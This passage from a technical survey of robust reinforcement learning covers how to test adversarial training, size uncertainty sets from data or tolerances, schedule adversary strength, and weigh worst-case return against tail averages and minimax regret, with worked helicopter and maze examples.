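| Both find a higher cost than the training record | The training adversary was weak |
| All three agree | The policy is probably as robust as it seemed, within this set |

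Unlike the other search, a grid search cannot get stuck at a local peak in the cost, but it can miss a narrow peak between grid points. If the cost is L-Lipschitz in a single parameter and the grid points are h apart, the worst case between two neighboring points is at most Lh/2 above the higher of them. The half-cheetah grid of Tanabe and colleagues has a friction spacing of 0.43, so if the return changes by at most 1,000 per unit of friction, the grid overstates the worst-case return by at most about 220. No such bound exists if the return drops abruptly between two grid points because the robot starts to fall over.

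Grids also become impractical as the number of parameters grows. Ten values for each of the hopper's 11 parameters make 100 billion combinations. New adversaries can still search such a set, but they need enough restarts. If one run in four reaches the worst peak, ten runs all miss it about 6 per cent of the time, but this rises to 82 per cent if only one run in 50 reaches it.

An adversary that applies forces is a policy, so no grid can cover everything it might do. A tester can still try a range of constant pushes in different directions. If one of these pushes does more damage than the trained adversary, the adversary is too weak.

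The search should also be tested on a policy with a known weakness. In the M2TD3 study, plain TD3 averaged a return of 734 on the pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, but only 24 at the worst grid point. If a new adversary can't push that policy's return well below 734, its failure to find a weakness in another policy is little evidence that the other policy is robust.

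## How large should the adversary's set be, and is worst-case return the right target?

Searching again for the worst environment can show that a policy is robust within its uncertainty set, but not that the set is the right one. A set that is too small leaves out conditions the policy will face. The more common complaint is that sets are too large, so worst-case training produces policies too cautious for the conditions they will face.

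*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller. If the adversary may choose physically impossible parameters, the controller has to give up performance in real flight to do better in conditions that cannot occur.

For example, suppose the helicopter's lift may be lower than the simulator's by a fraction ξ. The cost per trip is 1 + 20ξ for flying fast, 2 + 5ξ for flying cautiously, and always 4 for flying slowly. The table gives each policy's worst-case cost as the adversary's set grows.

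| Largest shortfall allowed | Fast | Cautious | Slow | Best worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2 | 2.25 | 4 | Fast |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 3 | 4 | Cautious |
| 50 per cent | 11 | 4.5 | 4 | Slow |

The best policy changes when the shortfall limit reaches 6.7 per cent and again at 40 per cent. If the real shortfall never exceeds 5 per cent, an engineer who allows for 50 per cent gets a policy that costs 2 to 3 more than necessary on every trip. Rectangularity can also make a policy cost more than necessary, even when every range is right, as in the warehouse example.

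### Sizing the set from data

When the set surrounds an estimated kernel, statistics can supply the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, start from a standard choice. After n observed transitions from a state-action pair, the set contains every next-state distribution within an L1 distance of

√[ (2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ) ]

from the observed frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, sets of this size contain the true distributions of all pairs at once.

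Their example has three states and one action. Ten observed transitions led to the first state three times, to the second twice and to the third five times. For 90 per cent confidence the radius is √(0.2 × log 240), or about 1.05, and two distributions can be at most 2 apart. The adversary can therefore move 0.52 of the probability, enough to make every transition lead to the third state. The set contains this kernel even though the data rule it out, since half of the observed transitions went to the other two states.

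Shrinking the radius to 0.1 takes about 1,100 observations here. With 100 states, four actions and 95 per cent confidence, the same radius takes about 15,700 observations for each state-action pair, or 6.3 million in total. Most of that comes from the factor 2^S. If the order of the states from best to worst were known in advance, S could replace 2^S, and about 2,700 observations per pair would be enough.

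Petrik and Russell argue that such sets are too large because their guarantee covers every policy and every value function, while the user needs it only for the computed policy. If the third state in the example has a future cost of 1 and the others have none, only the third state's probability matters. With a uniform prior and the ten observations, that probability is below about 0.71 with 96.7 per cent confidence, the level each of three pairs needs for 90 per cent overall. The set therefore needs to let the adversary raise the probability only to 0.71 rather than to 1.

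The values depend on the set and the right set depends on the values, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, alternates between the two. It builds a set just large enough for the current values, solves the robust MDP, and adds the new values to the list that the set must cover. It stops when the set is large enough for the policy it has produced. This may never happen, in which case the user can fall back on a larger Bayesian region.

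Tests on a single transition with five possible next states allowed the computed bound to fail 5 per cent of the time. The bounds from confidence regions never failed, while RSVF's failed about 5 per cent of the time, so its set was about as small as the guarantee permits. In tests on two complete MDPs, RSVF's bound never failed, so it was still too cautious there. In the single-transition tests, the true probabilities were drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, an advantage a real user may not have.

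None of these radii accounts for differences between where the data were collected and where the policy will be used. A million hospital records from one city give a very small radius, but the resulting set may exclude the model that describes patients in another city.

### Engineering tolerances

For physical parameters, the limits can come from the manufacturer's tolerances, the permitted payloads or friction measurements on the floors where the robot will work. The usual way to combine such ranges is a box, which lets every parameter reach its limit at once. Suppose each of 11 parameters raises the cost in proportion to its error, by 1 at its limit. The worst case over the box is then an increase of 11. If the errors are independent and each tolerance is three standard deviations, three standard deviations of the total increase is only √11, or about 3.3. The worst case over an ellipsoid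 with the tolerances as its half-widths is also √11.

The ellipsoid is the wrong choice if the errors share a cause. For example, cold weather may stiffen all of a robot's joints at once, which would make the corner of the box a realistic condition.

### Making the adversary stronger during training

A curriculum starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it as the policy improves. This makes training easier, but the designer still has to choose the adversary's final strength. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a simulated hopper against an adversary that applied torque to its joints. They raised the adversary's limit from 0.1 to 1.0 times the robot's own strength over 300 iterations. At full strength the adversary could make the task impossible, and the return fell to zero and stayed there for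 the rest of training.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, adjust how well the adversary chooses instead of how hard it can push. Their method, QARL, rewards the adversary for randomness, so that it picks a disturbance w with probability proportional to

exp( q(s, w)/α ),

where q(s, w) is the expected cost after w. Suppose one push leads to a cost of 3 and another to a cost of 1. With α = 10, the adversary picks the worse push 55 per cent of the time, with α = 1 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and with α = 0.1 practically always. Training moves α towards zero in limited steps, and only as long as the policy's return stays above a floor that the user sets.

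Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 control tasks. They measured return both against a new adversary trained on the frozen policy and without an adversary but with altered properties such as mass and friction. The table gives the change relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained with no adversary.

| Training method | Against a new adversary | With altered mass, friction and so on |
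|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with Langevin noise | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Fixed schedule for the adversary's strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| QARL's automatic schedule, applied to the force limit | −14.7% | −3.3% |

RARL did worse than SAC against a strong adversary, the situation RARL trains for, so it can't have just traded performance elsewhere for robustness. The adversary seems to have kept the policy from learning the task. Reddi and colleagues deliberately used strong forces, so the gap may be smaller with weaker ones.

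### Lost performance that robustness does not require

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of loss directly. Its adversary slightly perturbs the state the policy observes but leaves the robot's physics unchanged, so the results apply to uncertain kernels only by analogy.

The theory allows only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that restriction, some policy is optimal both with and without the adversary, so in principle robustness need not reduce the return when there is no attack. In practice, robust training reduced that return a great deal. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method with PPO on four simulated robots and reported the median agent. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across six kinds of attack.

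| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training lowered the ordinary return by 32 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to stationary points. The strongest adversary lowers the return of fragile policies so much that they form barriers between the robust ones, and gradient steps stop at a mediocre robust policy. In a problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at such a point.

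In BARPO, their remedy, the adversary looks for the perturbation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, whether or not it lowers the return most. The full method also mixes in the ordinary training objective, but even without that objective, the ordinary return was 75 to 156 per cent higher than under worst-case training. BARPO beat worst-case training on both measures in all four tasks, so most of the lost return came from a failure of optimisation. Testing with six attacks can't establish a true worst case, but the differences on three of the tasks are large.

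The accompanying convergence theorem covers worst-case training and guarantees only an approximately stationary policy. It assumes that the sampled gradients and the visit frequencies are Lipschitz, and that the cost is locally strongly concave in the perturbation, with curvature of at least μ. The bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps, and another that more steps don't reduce. The second term is proportional to δ/μ, where δ is the adversary's error. A policy that hardly reacts to small changes in its observations makes the cost almost flat in the perturbation, so the curvature assumption is hardest to meet for the policies that training is supposed to find.

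### Penalties and tail averages

A hard limit at 50 per cent allows a shortfall of 49 per cent but rules out one of 51 per cent. A penalty makes this change gradual and also smooths the objective. Suppose the adversary in the helicopter example may choose any ξ but incurs a penalty of κξ². With κ = 200, its best choice against the fast policy is a 5 per cent shortfall, which gives a penalised cost of 1.5, the lowest of the three policies. With κ = 50, the fast policy's penalised cost rises to 3, and the cautious policy is best at 2.13. The slow policy is not the best in either case, even though absurdly large shortfalls are still allowed. The user has to specify a nominal environment and a penalty for departing from it, and a value of κ is no easier to justify than a hard limit.

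One can also average over the worst fraction of environments. Dong and colleagues train against a group of m adversaries and optimise the average return over the k most damaging. Suppose there are ten helicopter simulators, nine with shortfalls of 0 to 8 per cent and one with 50. The slow policy is best in the worst case, but the average over the two worst simulators is 6.8 for the fast policy, 3.45 for the cautious one and 4 for the slow one, which makes the cautious policy best by that measure.

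This works because the ten simulators are fixed. In Dong and colleagues' objective, all m adversaries search the same set freely. If they all find the worst environment, the k lowest returns are equal and their average is the worst-case return. The objective is therefore less cautious only if some adversaries fail to find that environment. A tail average that is reliably less cautious needs a fixed probability distribution over environments, which the adversary may only reweight. For an average over the worst fifth, the adversary may multiply any environment's probability by at most five.

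Dong and colleagues also prove that a random sample of fixed adversaries can approximate the worst case if the return is Lipschitz in the adversary's parameters. If each random draw has a 1 per cent chance of being close enough to the worst adversary, about 300 draws give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that is close enough. The theorem assumes that the chance for each draw shrinks only in proportion to the permitted error, which is reasonable for a single parameter but not for the hopper's 11 parameters.

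### Minimax regret

In some environments, every policy fails. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal in one of two mazes, and failing gives a return of −10. In the first maze, policy A reaches the goal with a return of −2, the highest possible, while policy B takes a detour and gets −9. In the second maze, a wall blocks the goal, so both policies get −10. Their worst-case returns are therefore equal, and an adversary that minimises return will always choose the blocked maze, where training cannot improve either policy.

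Regret separates them. The regret of a policy in an environment is its cost minus the lowest cost that any policy could achieve there:

regret(π, p) = J(π, p) − min over π′ of J(π′, p).

In the blocked maze both policies have zero regret. In the open maze A's regret is 0 and B's is 7. Minimax regret minimises the highest regret over the set, so it selects A. Dennis and colleagues give an example where the worst-case rule does more harm than leaving two policies tied. One policy always earns 0, and the other earns 100 in one environment and −1 in a second. The worst-case rule selects the policy that always earns 0, because the other policy's lowest return is −1.

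Minimising the highest regret also reduces the damage from a set that is too large. With lift shortfalls of up to 50 per cent, the highest regret is 7 for the fast helicopter policy, 3 for the slow one and 1 for the cautious one. This rule therefore selects the cautious policy, whereas maximising worst-case return would select the slow one.

The adversary now needs to know the best achievable return in every environment it considers. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, estimates this using a second agent. Both agents attempt each environment, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the second agent jointly do the best they can, the first agent has a minimax-regret policy.

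In tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for worst-case training and none for domain randomisation. PAIRED agents solved a second maze in 18 per cent of trials, and agents trained with the other two methods never solved it. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each. In the hopper test, PAIRED kept the task solvable after the limit on the adversary's strength had reached its maximum.

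*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret against a different failure, goal misgeneralisation. An agent with this failure remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. For example, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner learns to go to the corner.

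Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner can lose at most 0.01 of average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. Its regret in one of the other mazes can be as high as 1. A policy whose highest regret is 0.01 must be within 0.01 of the best return in every maze. This assumes the policy can see the whole maze, so that zero regret is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that worst-case training can misgeneralise when the best achievable return is low in some situations, for the same reason that it could not separate policies A and B.

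In their experiments on this task, domain randomisation failed until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while every regret-based method tested succeeded at 1 per cent. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than domain randomisation because it used the highest return seen so far as its estimate of the best achievable return. High returns were rare in the mazes that distinguished the two goals, so the method underestimated regret there. When a graph algorithm supplied the true maximum instead, the same method worked in all three tasks, even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

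High regret also doesn't always mean that the agent can improve. Suppose one environment hides the cheese behind one of two closed doors, so that any policy has a regret of at least 0.5 there. Once the agent's regret is below 0.5 everywhere else, the adversary presents only the doors, even if the agent still has a regret of 0.4 in mazes it could learn to solve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning does stagnate in this way. Their refinement keeps the bound on the highest regret and continues to improve the policy in the other environments.

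### The case for worst-case return

A policy with low regret can still have a high cost. Suppose the helicopter could lose 50 per cent of its lift, and its battery runs out if a trip's cost exceeds 4.2. The cautious policy has the lowest maximum regret, but its cost can reach 4.5, while the slow policy's cost never exceeds 4. When exceeding a fixed limit would be disastrous, worst-case cost is the right target because it bounds the cost in every environment in the set.

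Worst-case return also needs no prior probabilities. A tail average depends on how many environments of each kind are in the sample. Adding ten mild simulators to the original ten halves the weight of the dangerous one in the average over the worst fifth, even though the danger is the same. The worst-case return doesn't change. This suits it to a new treatment or machine, where people can often agree on what is possible long before anyone can say how likely it is.

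A low guaranteed return can still be useful to know. Petrik and Russell point out that it can lead an organisation to keep its existing policy or to collect more data before changing anything. Examining the environment that produced the bound helps with that decision. If an engineer can show that this environment cannot occur, they should remove it from the set; otherwise, the caution is justified.
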